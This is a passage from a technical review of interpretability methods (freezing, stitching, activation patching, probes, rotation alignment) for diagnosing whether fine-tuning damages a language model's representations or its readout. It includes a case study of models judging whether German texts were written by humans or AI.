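| Freeze attention | 16% / −1% | 43% / −1% | 7% / −1% | 30% / 0% |
| Freeze feed-forward blocks | 28% / −6% | 8% / −23% | 40% / −4% | 48% / −16% |
| Freeze all output embeddings | 3% / −1% | −4% / +3% | 0% / 0% | −2% / +1% |
| Raise ε for output embeddings | 15% / 0% | 30% / +6% | 6% / 0% | 33% / +1% |

Freezing the feed-forward blocks had the largest effect when fine-tuning on English instructions. Slowing the training of the output embeddings was much more effective with Korean instructions than with English ones. Only Pythia-410M was trained with the same learning rate on both datasets, so the other model's results may partly reflect that difference.

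Completely freezing the output embeddings didn't help with Korean instructions. Han and colleagues suggest that this also blocked changes to the embeddings of common tokens that had been compensating for damage elsewhere. Freezing attention removed more forgetting than raising ε did in Pythia-410M and slightly less in Pythia-1.4B, while barely reducing learning. Han and colleagues leave open whether attention contributes separately to forgetting. The table is therefore evidence that the output embeddings of rare tokens contribute to forgetting, but it doesn't rule out other locations.

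Freezing the feed-forward blocks in Pythia-1.4B removed nearly half of the forgetting but also a sixth of the learning. Such a result can mean simply that the model learned less. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found an extreme example when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't:

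| Trained weights | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Feed-forward input weights only | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward output weights only | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, but no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Freezing the feed-forward blocks seemed to protect old facts, but the model then learned almost no new ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that learning less prevented the forgetting, regardless of which weights they froze.

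Freezing only part of each feed-forward block can be more informative. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, taught a model that processes text and images five skills in sequence. Training all the feed-forward weights in its language model improved the new skills by an average of 31.1 points and lowered scores on eight other benchmarks by 15.7. Freezing the blocks' output weights improved the new skills by nearly as much, 30.5 points, but lowered the other scores by only 2.1. With those weights frozen, training could change when a neuron was active but not the direction of what it added to the residual stream. The effect was weaker in two other models, where freezing reduced the loss from 16.3 to 8.7 points and from 10.9 to 4.6, and the new skills improved by 6.9 and 0.9 points less.

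Much of the loss in these experiments may have been a bias towards certain answers. After Zhu and colleagues trained the feed-forward blocks on counting objects, the model described ordinary pictures with phrases such as "There are 2 photos in the photo", though it still recognised the objects. Freezing the output weights may therefore have protected the model's choice of answers more than its knowledge, and an investigator would need the earlier output checks to tell whether it did.

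Individual parameters can also be chosen for freezing by their effect on old knowledge. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) freezes every parameter whose gradients for the old and new knowledge conflict, and reports negligible forgetting when all the old data are available. Because the method selects parameters whose updates would harm the old knowledge, its success is little evidence of where the harm occurs unless the investigator also checks where the frozen parameters are.

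### Why causal shares need not add up to 100%

Each causal share comes from a separate run and measures how much of the forgetting would have been prevented by freezing one group, so the shares need not add up to 100%. If two changes cause forgetting only in combination, freezing either one prevents all of it, and their shares add up to 200%. If either change alone would cause the same forgetting, freezing just one prevents none of it, and their shares add up to zero. A group has a negative share if its changes were compensating for damage elsewhere, because freezing it makes the forgetting worse.

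For these reasons, it is unsafe to treat the shares as parts of a total. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiments, the shares of the nine groups add up to 123% in TinyLlama and 70% in Pythia-410M, where one band of the body has a share of −29%. Random variation also affects the shares, because most of the freezing results are averages of only two runs. When Han and colleagues raised ε in Pythia-410M, the reduction in forgetting ranged from 5% to 47% across six seeds. Finding the joint contribution of several groups requires freezing them together.

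The method failed when the ordinary run was unstable. At the best learning rate for Korean, forgetting in Pythia-160M exceeded 3 nats, so the typical probability of the right token fell at least twentyfold. Freezing any of the nine bands left forgetting the same or made it worse. At a learning rate 30 times lower, forgetting in the ordinary run was about 0.5 nats, and the lowest band of output embeddings had a share of 69%. A share near zero in a collapsing run is therefore not evidence that a part is harmless.

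### Training only the circuit

The reverse of protecting a circuit is to freeze everything outside it. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) used this method, which they call circuit-targeted fine-tuning, to extend sentiment classification from Indonesian to Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau. Their main model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and they used only 25 to 100 training examples per language.

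To find the circuit, they first calculated each attention head's average activation over Indonesian examples with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative labels. They subtracted this average from the head's activation on an input and estimated what the remainder contributed to the answer:

head score = contribution to the correct label − average contribution to the other labels.

They selected the heads with the highest scores, then the heads that contributed most to those, for three rounds in all. They then removed heads that added little, using a measure that scored a circuit higher if it worked alone and if disabling it lowered accuracy. This left about 63 of the model's 512 heads. Disabling them lowered accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, while disabling the same number of random heads outside the circuit lowered it by 14%.

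Nur'aini and colleagues then trained only these heads and the normalisation parameters, which rescale the input to each component. Together they made up 2.4% of the model. As a control, they trained the same number of random heads outside the circuit, along with the normalisation parameters. These were the average accuracies:

| What they trained | Sentiment, new languages | Sentiment, Indonesian | Emotion, Indonesian | Topic, Indonesian |
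|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% | 73.5% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Circuit heads | 54.4% | 69.5% | 40.2% | 69.3% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6% | 70.3% | 36.1% | 64.3% |
| Everything | 55.3% | 62.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% |

Training only the circuit preserved much more of the old abilities than training the whole model, with almost the same gain in the new languages. In the control, training random heads preserved Indonesian sentiment about as well, with a difference of 0.8 points, or about three of the 400 test questions. For this task, most of the protection probably came from training few parameters rather than from choosing the circuit.

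The circuit did better than random heads on the other two tasks, by 4 points on emotion and 5 on topics. In a larger, 3-billion-parameter model, the circuit was about 3 points better on emotion, but random heads were slightly better on topics. The collapse after full training may also be partly superficial. With five equally common emotions, guessing would be right 20% of the time, so a score of 6.1% suggests that the model often gave answers that weren't emotions.

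Changes outside the selected heads can also affect the result. In a further experiment, training only the normalisation parameters left accuracy on Indonesian sentiment at 73.8%, and training only the circuit heads lowered it to 71.9%. Training both lowered it to 69.5%, which is 2.7 points below what the separate effects would predict if added together. This difference is small for a test of 400 questions, but it illustrates why an investigator should train two parts separately as well as together.

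### A two-by-two training design

The same approach can test the two sides of the boundary. The investigator fine-tunes the base model three times on the same data, once with all layers free, once with the upper layers frozen, and once with the lower layers frozen. The base model itself serves as the fourth condition, since a model with both halves frozen learns nothing. This design is based on the freezing experiments above and is not a published protocol.

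The investigator can calculate the interaction from the four old-task accuracies with the formula from the swapping test. The hybrids in that test combine layers from finished models, but here each half learns while the other half stays as it was in the base model. Suppose that the base model scores 90% on the old task:

| Only lower layers trained | Only upper layers trained | Both trained | What the pattern suggests |
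|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 70% | The loss depends on changes below the boundary, so drift is the likely cause |
| 90% | 70% | 70% | The loss depends on changes to the reader |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Either half can cause the loss, so the ordinary run's cause remains unclear |
| 88% | 88% | 70% | Most of the loss requires changes in both halves |
| 65% | 65% | 85% | The halves adapt to each other, and freezing either makes the other's changes more harmful |

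These interpretations hold only if the runs being compared perform equally well on the new task. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only attention appeared harmless, but the model had learned just 1% of the new facts.

In the run with frozen upper layers, the lower layers have to produce states that the frozen layers convert into new-task answers. This may require more drift than ordinary fine-tuning does, so the investigator should measure drift on old-task inputs in both runs. If drift is much larger with the upper layers frozen, a drop in old-task performance in that run doesn't show that the ordinary run's smaller drift was harmful.

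If a model uses one matrix for both input and output embeddings, that matrix lies on both sides of the boundary. The investigator can freeze it in every run, including the run where nothing else is frozen, or give the model separate input and output copies before training. Either choice changes the original training, so the investigator should check that the forgetting still occurs.

A control run should freeze the same number of parameters as the half-frozen runs, but choose them at random from the whole model. If the two halves differ in size, each needs its own control. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning loses 20 points, freezing the lower half prevents 15 of those losses, and freezing random parameters prevents 14, with equal learning in both frozen runs. Then the benefit probably comes from restricting training in general, and there is little evidence that it matters whether the frozen parameters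 are in the lower half.

Comparing these results with the swapping test can show whether the lower and upper layers changed in response to each other. Suppose that accuracy falls to 70% when the investigator joins the ordinary run's lower layers to the base model's upper layers, but stays at 88% when the lower layers are trained with the upper layers frozen. The new task then didn't require the lower layers to become incompatible with the base model's upper layers. They probably changed more in the ordinary run because the upper layers were changing too.

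## A full diagnosis: how fine-tuning changed judgments of who wrote a text

Laubrock combined output checks, probes, stitching, patching and new training runs to study one judgment, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. This judgment is well suited to diagnosis because the investigator knows the right answer for every text and the evidence is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall facts. Simple word counts can also show, without looking inside a model, whether the texts contain that evidence.

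The study used three sets of German texts:

- Chats: 300 messages, cut to their first 25 words. Students wrote 61 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the others on the same topics.
- News: 103 segments of local newspaper articles, 38 by a journalist and 65 by GPT-5.4.
- Textbooks: 119 chapter summaries taken from the books and 119 that ChatGPT wrote for the same chapters.

Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning here means the whole process that turns a base model into an assistant, usually supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues followed by training on preferences or rewards. Both versions received the same plain prompt, so differences in format can't explain a difference between them. A text's score was the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the two options.

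### The answers before and after fine-tuning

A positive d′ means AI texts tended to score higher than human texts, and a negative one means the reverse. Each cell of the table gives d′ before and after fine-tuning. The last row gives the median for probes trained on the models' activations.

| Model | Chats | News | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
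| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
| Probes | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons and by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The average fell in all six model families, though only slightly in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

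Most of the base models were already poor at judging who wrote a text. Their d′ averaged 0.09 (an AUC of about 0.52), and only five of their 18 values exceed 0.4. The fine-tuned models' d′ averaged −0.25 (an AUC of about 0.43). On the textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B clearly became worse at something it could do before, but in many other cases fine-tuning took a model from near chance to slightly below it.

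The wording of the prompt also mattered. Across three wordings, the average fall was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with every wording. Moving the question from after the text to before it changed the measured effect of fine-tuning by 0.30 on average, while the average size of the effect was 0.43. The average fall is therefore reasonably stable, but a single cell is weak evidence.

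A shifted threshold can't explain the errors in Laubrock's models, because their ranking of the texts was poor and often reversed, which no threshold can correct. The models did give the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of the 36 conditions in the table, which suggests a badly placed threshold. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a case where that was the main fault. A small Qwen model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from its premises, but its scores ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

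No general "AI" feature held across the three sets, so a reversed ranking doesn't mean that the models used such a feature with its sign flipped. A probe trained on the news texts had a d′ of about −0.5 on the chats. A model that relied on the same cues everywhere could therefore do well on one set and below chance on another. On the chats, most fine-tuned models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read text as signs of AI, but the AI messages differed from the students' messages in having more verbs and a more varied vocabulary.

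Laubrock also tested whether correct examples would remove the difference. With 16 labelled texts in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, so part of the poor performance came from a correctable mistake about which cues indicate which kind of author. But the fine-tuned model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons between them, so this mistake doesn't account for the effect of fine-tuning.

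Three of the base models have published checkpoints from each stage of fine-tuning. In most cases the fall happened during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages added little. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed within 0.04 of zero.

### What probes could still read

The probes in the table used the state at the last prompt position, two thirds of the way up the network. They separated the two kinds of text far better than the models' answers did. Classifiers that counted words did at least as well as the probes, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two sets. Useful evidence was therefore available to the models, but it was largely ordinary vocabulary and style.

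When a probe is more accurate than the model's own answers, the fault may lie in the reader, but other evidence is needed to establish that. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple example of why. Suppose a model always gives one class a score of 0 and the other a score of either −2 or −1, depending on the right answer. It always chooses the first class, yet the right answer can always be read from the second score. In the paper's test of Pythia-1.4B on recalling which item belonged to which name, a classifier trained on the final internal state did no better on the model's errors than one trained only on its output scores.

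To look for that evidence, Laubrock divided the model by position, whereas the boundary used so far runs across all positions at one layer. He treated the states at the text's own positions as the representation, and the processing at later positions, which hold the question and the answer cue, as the reader.

Probes transferred between the base and fine-tuned models at the text positions with little loss, at most 0.15 d′ at any depth when averaged over the models. The test could have missed a moderate change on the news and textbook texts, because probes often reached the highest measurable d′ there. On the chats, where d′ was low enough for a decline to show, the largest loss in any model was 0.16.

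At the last position, the loss in d′ grew with depth, averaging 0.7–1.9 in the upper third of the network. Newly trained probes still worked there, so fine-tuning had mostly rearranged the information. But in four of the six families, these probes did worse than in the base model on at least one set of texts, so the last position, where the answer forms, had also lost some readable information. In Gemma 3 4B, their d′ on the textbook summaries fell by 0.90.

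CKA showed the same contrast between positions. In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, it was 0.97 or higher at the text positions, but its median at the answer position was between 0.65 and 0.85. The high values alone are weak evidence of similarity, because with 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions, the approximation given earlier predicts a CKA of about 0.94 even for unrelated random data. In the Gemma models, the median CKA at the text positions was lower, at about 0.8, so the claim that their text representation hardly changed depends on the probes.

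### Early layers carried the change

Laubrock then stitched layers from base models to layers from their supervised fine-tuned checkpoints, without a trained layer in between. Only Apertus and OLMo 2 had both published checkpoints and a clear change to trace. If fine-tuning had changed only the last layers, each hybrid would have behaved like the model that supplied its upper layers.

The opposite happened on the textbook summaries. In OLMo 2, the first 6 fine-tuned layers under base upper layers gave a d′ of −0.48, almost the same as the fine-tuned model's −0.50. The first 16 base layers under fine-tuned upper layers gave −0.01, slightly better than the base model's −0.12. For Apertus, the published values fill all four cells of the swapping test with the boundary after layer 8 of 32:

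| Texts | Base model | Only lower layers changed | Only upper layers changed | Fine-tuned model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 0.43 | −0.50 | 0.59 | −0.04 | +0.30 |
| Chats | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.73 | −0.38 |

On the textbook summaries, the new lower layers caused the whole decline, and the new upper layers partly offset it. On the chats, either change alone lowered the score by less than 0.1, but both together lowered it by 0.50, so neither half was responsible by itself at this boundary. With the boundary after layer 16, the fine-tuned lower layers alone lowered the score on the chats to −0.70. The change had therefore accumulated by the middle of the network on both sets, but the changes in the first eight layers were enough to cause the decline only on the textbook summaries.

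These results rule out a change confined to the last layers, but they don't support a general rule that fine-tuning acts early, because different effects of the same kind of training can depend on different layers. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models settle on their next token in later layers than base models do, and that intervening on late feed-forward blocks had the largest effect on this delay.

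The sizes in the table call for caution because several hybrids scored outside the range of their two parent models. The Apertus hybrid with a d′ of −0.50 scored much worse than either parent. It also placed only 39% of its probability on the two answer words, compared with 68% in the base model and 83% in the fine-tuned one. Replacing just the first layer of the base model with its fine-tuned version raised d′ to 0.73, better than either parent. Of the 36 hybrids tested on the textbook summaries, ten were reliably outside the parents' range, six from Apertus and four from OLMo 2.

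As a control, Laubrock tested the hybrids on whether statements about diverse facts were true, a judgment that fine-tuning had barely changed. The hybrids stayed within 0.08 of the parents' range, so stitching doesn't disrupt these models in general. But d′ was well above 1 on the facts and near zero on the textbook summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder many texts. A better control would be a judgment that was near chance both before and after fine-tuning, but Laubrock did not run one.

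Stitching also doesn't show that the early layers compute the changed judgment. They might encode the instruction slightly differently, causing the base model's upper layers to produce a different judgment. The experiment shows only that the early weights are enough to transfer the difference to the other model.

### The states after the text carried the difference

Patching by position showed where in the prompt the change was. Laubrock copied one model's states into the other at a single layer, either at the tokens of the text or at all later positions. The table gives the results for the textbook summaries at layer 16, except for text states in OLMo 2, where it gives the range over all 12 layers tested.

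| Model receiving the states | Unchanged | With the other model's text states | With its states after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |

At this layer, the text states transferred none of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models, and the states after the text transferred all of it in both directions. The results for the chats were largely the same, although fine-tuning had improved OLMo 2's judgments there. Some values again overshot. The base Apertus model fell to −0.42, far below the fine-tuned model it was supposed to match, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

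Patching at layer 16 can't rule out that the text states are involved. By then, later positions have already received information from the text over 16 layers, and the patch leaves that information in place. Laubrock therefore repeated the exchange at 12 layers from the bottom to the top of the network.

In Apertus, the text states mattered in the lower half of the layers. Putting the fine-tuned model's text states into the base model lowered its d′ from 0.43 to between 0.21 and 0.33 at layers 2 to 12, a drop of 22–46% of the difference between the models. The reverse exchange restored 30–64% of the difference at layers 4 to 12. Neither exchange had any effect from layer 14 upwards. In OLMo 2, text states had no clear effect at any layer. Below layer 12, the states at the instruction before the text accounted for about a third to a half of the difference, as much as those at the positions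 after the text. The instruction mentions that the author may be a human or an AI, so fine-tuning may have changed how the model processes the task before it reaches the text.

Even so, exchanging one layer at a time can miss a gradual effect. Replacing the text states at all layers up to a given depth would be a stronger test, but Laubrock did not run it.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used an exchange that does cover all layers at once. In three models they had fine-tuned on 12 behaviours, they swapped the stored attention data through which later positions read earlier ones. Habits such as always answering in German mostly moved with the stored data, but abilities such as extracting structured records mostly didn't. Swapping the data for a few positions in the system prompt and chat template produced most of the effect, and also swapping the data for the user's text usually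 changed little. This agrees with Laubrock's result that the text's own states are not the main carrier. However, Loos and Eberle's fine-tuning added behaviours, and the fine-tuned models depended less on the stored data when training used a higher learning rate or changed all the weights.

Laubrock also tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's state. In several conditions with a strongly negative d′, pushing the last position's state towards "AI" made the model favour "human". Laubrock points out that this result is nearly circular as causal proof of a reversed reader, because the direction was the difference between the average AI state and the average human state at the position that produces the answer. If AI texts already score lower than human texts, moving along that difference should lower the score.

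### A judgment that fine-tuning repaired

The same methods gave a different picture for a judgment that improved. The task was to decide whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", are true. Laubrock used 748 public pairs of true and false statements, for which the highest measurable d′ is 4.54. Probes reached that maximum in all six base models, but the answers of several did not:

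| Model | Answers, base model | Answers, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models may have ignored the word "not". A probe trained on the plain statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") labeled true negated statements false and false ones true, as it would if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe labeled them correctly.

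Fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 encoded the statement, and the base model's upper layers could already read the new encoding. Copying only the statement's own states from the fine-tuned model into the base model transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12. The result was similar, at 75%, when the statement came before the question, so the change didn't depend on knowing the task in advance. From the probes at the last position alone, the repair would look like a change only in how the model read its states, because the probes were at their maximum before and after fine-tuning while the answers improved greatly.

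In the other three models that Laubrock traced, the statement's states alone transferred at most 19% to 45% of the repair, depending on the model. In all four models, the states after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network upwards. The Gemma results are less certain, because the Gemma base models placed only about a fifth to a quarter of the probability on the two answer words.

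The OLMo 2 result is a positive control for the authorship task. The same exchange in the same model detected a changed representation when there was one, so finding none in the authorship task is evidence against a changed representation there. The exchange is less sensitive in that task, however, because fine-tuning changed d′ by only 0.38 on the textbook summaries, compared with more than 2 on the negated statements. It could have missed a small contribution from the text states.

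*Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz) describes another case where fine-tuning connected existing information to an answer. A probe on a base model's activations could detect how a moral question was framed, but this information had no causal effect on the model's verdict until after instruction tuning.

### Teaching the judgment directly

To test whether training data can determine how a model reads the same texts, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model in five ways. Every run used the same 20,000 conversations from the model's original fine-tuning data. Four of the conditions added 1,994 judgments of news texts, in the same layout as the test questions. The labels were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI, or else they answered an unrelated question about the topic. The table gives the average d′ over three runs:

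| Added judgments | New texts like those in training | News | Textbooks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved judgments of the newspaper and textbook texts but reversed judgments of the chats. Training on random labels or on the unrelated question did not produce the improvement, so the content of the labels mattered.

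Probes at the text positions transferred between the base and newly trained models with almost no loss, while the representations at the last position changed considerably. The size of that change did not reliably predict its effect on the answers. On the news segments, base-model probes lost 2.09 d′ in the upper layers after fine-tuning with correct labels. They still lost 0.86 d′ after fine-tuning with random labels, which had barely affected the answers.

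The reversal on the chats apparently happened because fine-tuning taught the models to use a signal that the base model already contained, even where it was misleading. Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the base model, before this fine-tuning, and applied it to the 300 chats. It sorted them slightly backwards, with a d′ of −0.44. Across individual messages, the answers of the models trained with correct labels had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores, compared with 0.04 for models trained with random labels. Classifiers based on words or short letter sequences from the same news texts predicted the answers less well, and the probe's correlation stayed near 0.6 after Laubrock controlled for either of them.

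This is the strongest evidence in the study that changing the reader can change the judgment, because Laubrock controlled the training. But it doesn't explain the original fall in d′. Without added judgments, the new training left d′ near the base model's values on all three sets, whereas the official supervised fine-tuning had lowered it to about −0.5 on the news and textbook texts. The new runs used about 2% of the official data and trained only small adapters, and either difference could explain why they didn't reproduce the fall.

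A search of OLMo 2's 939,344 official training conversations found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true and none to judge who wrote a text. So fine-tuning may improve the kinds of judgment it includes and accidentally disturb others. But the search relied on fixed patterns of words, and no experiment has yet tested this explanation by removing or adding such conversations.

### How far the diagnosis holds

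Other researchers can't check the authorship results directly, because no one has asked the students to consent to publication, the newspaper texts are confidential and the textbook summaries are under copyright. The news segments come from only 14 articles, so the confidence intervals for them are probably too narrow. The analysis of negated statements is the better test for anyone who wants to reproduce the method, because its data and code are public.

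The fall may also be limited to fairly small models. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models as judges of authorship and found that success depended mainly on the judge's capability. In Laubrock's pilot study on the chats, confidence ratings from GPT-5.4-mini ranked the messages well below chance, with an AUC of 0.20–0.34 depending on the prompt. Ratings from the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.69–0.90.

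Laubrock also asked the models whether hotel reviews were genuine, but the results were unclear. Fine-tuning changed d′ by at most 0.44, and the direction varied by model. The states after the review carried the change in only two of the four exchanges tested.

The most important missing experiment is to repeat the official fine-tuning while holding the states of the text in place, for example by penalizing their movement. Without it, no one can say how much of the fall would have occurred if the representation of the text had not changed.

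The diagnosis held up for two models, Apertus and OLMo 2. Supervised fine-tuning changed their authorship judgments, although probes could still read authorship from the states at the text positions. By the middle of the network, the change was already present in the states after the text. If the boundary between representation and reader is drawn where the text ends, the change is mainly in the reader, with some representation drift in Apertus's lower layers. If the boundary is drawn across all positions at layer 16, the same finding counts as representation drift, because the fine-tuned model's states at that layer are enough to make the base model's upper layers misjudge the texts.

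## Why the two causes cannot always be separated

Further experiments could answer many of the open questions about the authorship judgments. But some questions about drift and rewiring have no single answer, however many experiments an investigator runs. This is because the diagnosis depends on the boundary, a representation has no fixed coordinates, training changes both halves of the model at once, and a network can compensate for damage.

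### One mismatch with two descriptions

Sang-Il Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, gives a short derivation of the coordinate problem. Let h be the state at the boundary, written as a row of numbers, and let W be the first weight matrix of the reader, which computes hW. Let Q be any rotation. Then QQᵀ is the identity matrix, which leaves every state as it is. Rotating the state and counter-rotating the reader gives

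(hQ)(QᵀW) = h(QQᵀ)W = hW.

The rest of the reader receives the same numbers as before, so the model gives the same output for every input.

If fine-tuning rotates the representation from h to hQ and leaves the reader W unchanged, the reader computes hQW and performance on the old task drops. But hQW equals h(QW), which is what the model would compute if the representation had stayed fixed and the reader had rotated instead. The two changes therefore produce the same function, as in cases A and B of the two-dimensional example.

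Fine-tuning usually moves both the features and the reader. Suppose it rotates both features in that example by 90 degrees and the reader by 60. The output becomes 0.87f₁ − 0.5f₂, which is too low when both features are present, so accuracy falls to 75%. Only the 30-degree gap between the features and the reader affects the output. That gap can be described as features that rotated too far, if the axes turn with the reader, or as a reader that rotated too little, if the axes turn with the features.

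This ambiguity applies only to changes that a rotation can undo. Rotation preserves the features' lengths and the angles between them, so it cannot separate two features that have merged, as in case C.

In a transformer, the rotation also has to extend through the whole model, because the residual stream carries each state from layer to layer. According to *ARO* (2026), a study of training methods, the embeddings, all the layers and the output step must share the same rotation to preserve the output exactly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that rotating a model this way leaves its outputs unchanged. However, Sang-Il Han notes that the rescaling step between components is compatible with any rotation in its plain form, but not, in general, when the model has learned a separate scale for each dimension.

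### What a shared starting point fixes

The best reply to the coordinate argument is that fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so both models begin with the same axes and the investigator can keep using those axes throughout. An experiment can then distinguish cases A and B, because putting the fine-tuned model's lower layers under the base model's upper layers reproduces the loss in case A but not in case B. Freezing the input embeddings or the output step during fine-tuning strengthens the reply, because the model can't rotate as a whole if those parts stay fixed.

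When two models start from the same weights, how closely their internal axes match depends on how much training follows. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed most of another copy's internal states less accurately than a constant average would have. After a single fitted rotation, the reconstruction explained 85–99% of the variance, and statistical tests could not distinguish that rotation from a random one.

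Representations also drifted between two checkpoints from the same training run. The autoencoder's explained variance fell from 0.91 at step 3,000 to −0.86 at step 143,000, and a fitted rotation raised it to 0.73. The size of the rotation implies that a typical direction had turned by about 44 degrees. This is one comparison in a small model, and it spans nearly all of pretraining, which usually changes a model far more than fine-tuning does. Still, the base model's axes are a less reliable reference after long further training than after a few hundred steps.

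There is some evidence that coordinated rotation also happens after pretraining. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-training turned the main input and output directions of individual weight matrices by nearly the same rotation. This makes rotations that cancel across the model a practical concern, though it doesn't show that the observed rotations cancel.

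An investigator can test for an overall rotation, as Zhou did in *Same Targets, Different Computation*. If H₀ and H₁ hold the two models' states for the same prompts, with one row per state, the best rotation R is the one that minimises

‖H₁R − H₀‖².

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of H₁ᵀH₀. For each of the five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Zhou fitted the rotation on half of the prompts and measured the interaction on the other half. The interaction averaged 1.609 logits without the alignment and 1.615 with it, and was positive in all five pairs. So a rotation of the whole representation can't explain why the tuned late layers had more effect on the tuned model's own states.

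The check covers only a rotation that is the same for every input, not stretching or changes that depend on the prompt. The directions along which the states vary most dominate the fit, so it could miss a rotation confined to a few weak directions that the old task needs. The fit also can't show which half moved. Zhou studied behaviour that training had added, so a diagnosis of forgetting should repeat the fit on old-task prompts. If a hybrid fails without the alignment and works with it, the failure came largely from a change of coordinates, and the fine-tuned model's own reader may have followed that change.

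### When a loss belongs to both halves

Even with agreed coordinates, the two halves don't change independently. In the feature-reader model, training on the new task moves each feature along the new reader, by the rule given earlier. Masip and colleagues derive the matching rule for the reader:

Δw_B = −η Σᵢ (Σⱼ γⱼ Sᵢⱼ − βᵢ) φᵢ.

The bracket is the same as in the rule for the features. Features move along the reader, and the reader moves along a weighted sum of the features, so each step in one alters the next step in the other. Freezing the reader would therefore change how the features move, so the features have no independent movement that an investigator could subtract from the total.

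In the example with the 30-degree gap, putting the base model's features back under the fine-tuned reader leaves accuracy at 75%, and putting the base reader back on the rotated features lowers it to 50%. Neither replacement restores the ability, although turning either half by 30 degrees would. Averaging over both orders of replacement, as in the swapping test, attributes the whole 25-point loss to the features. Someone who describes the same model as having a lagging reader would attribute it to the reader. Both attributions are conventions, and no further measurement on these models can decide between them.

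The interaction, by contrast, can be calculated from the four accuracies without a rule for dividing the loss, once the investigator has fixed the boundary, the prompts and the score. In this example it is +50 points. It also shows how much the choice of rule matters, because when the interaction is zero, both orders of replacement give the same shares.

The two causes can be separated cleanly in some models. Zhou measured the interaction on a common set of prompts in seven published models, all fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. It ranged from −0.54 logits in OpenMath2 to 2.20 in the final version of Tulu. The Tulu developers also published earlier stages, where the interaction was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.73 after preference training. These figures are for new behaviour, not forgetting, and the stages differ in more than the amount of training. But if the interaction also grows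 over training when a model forgets, an investigator with intermediate checkpoints should start with the earliest one that shows the loss, because the two causes may be easier to separate there.

### Preventing a change and undoing it

Freezing one part of a model during fine-tuning also changes how every other part develops. So even if freezing that part prevents a drop in performance, the change in that part isn't necessarily what damaged the model fine-tuned without freezing.

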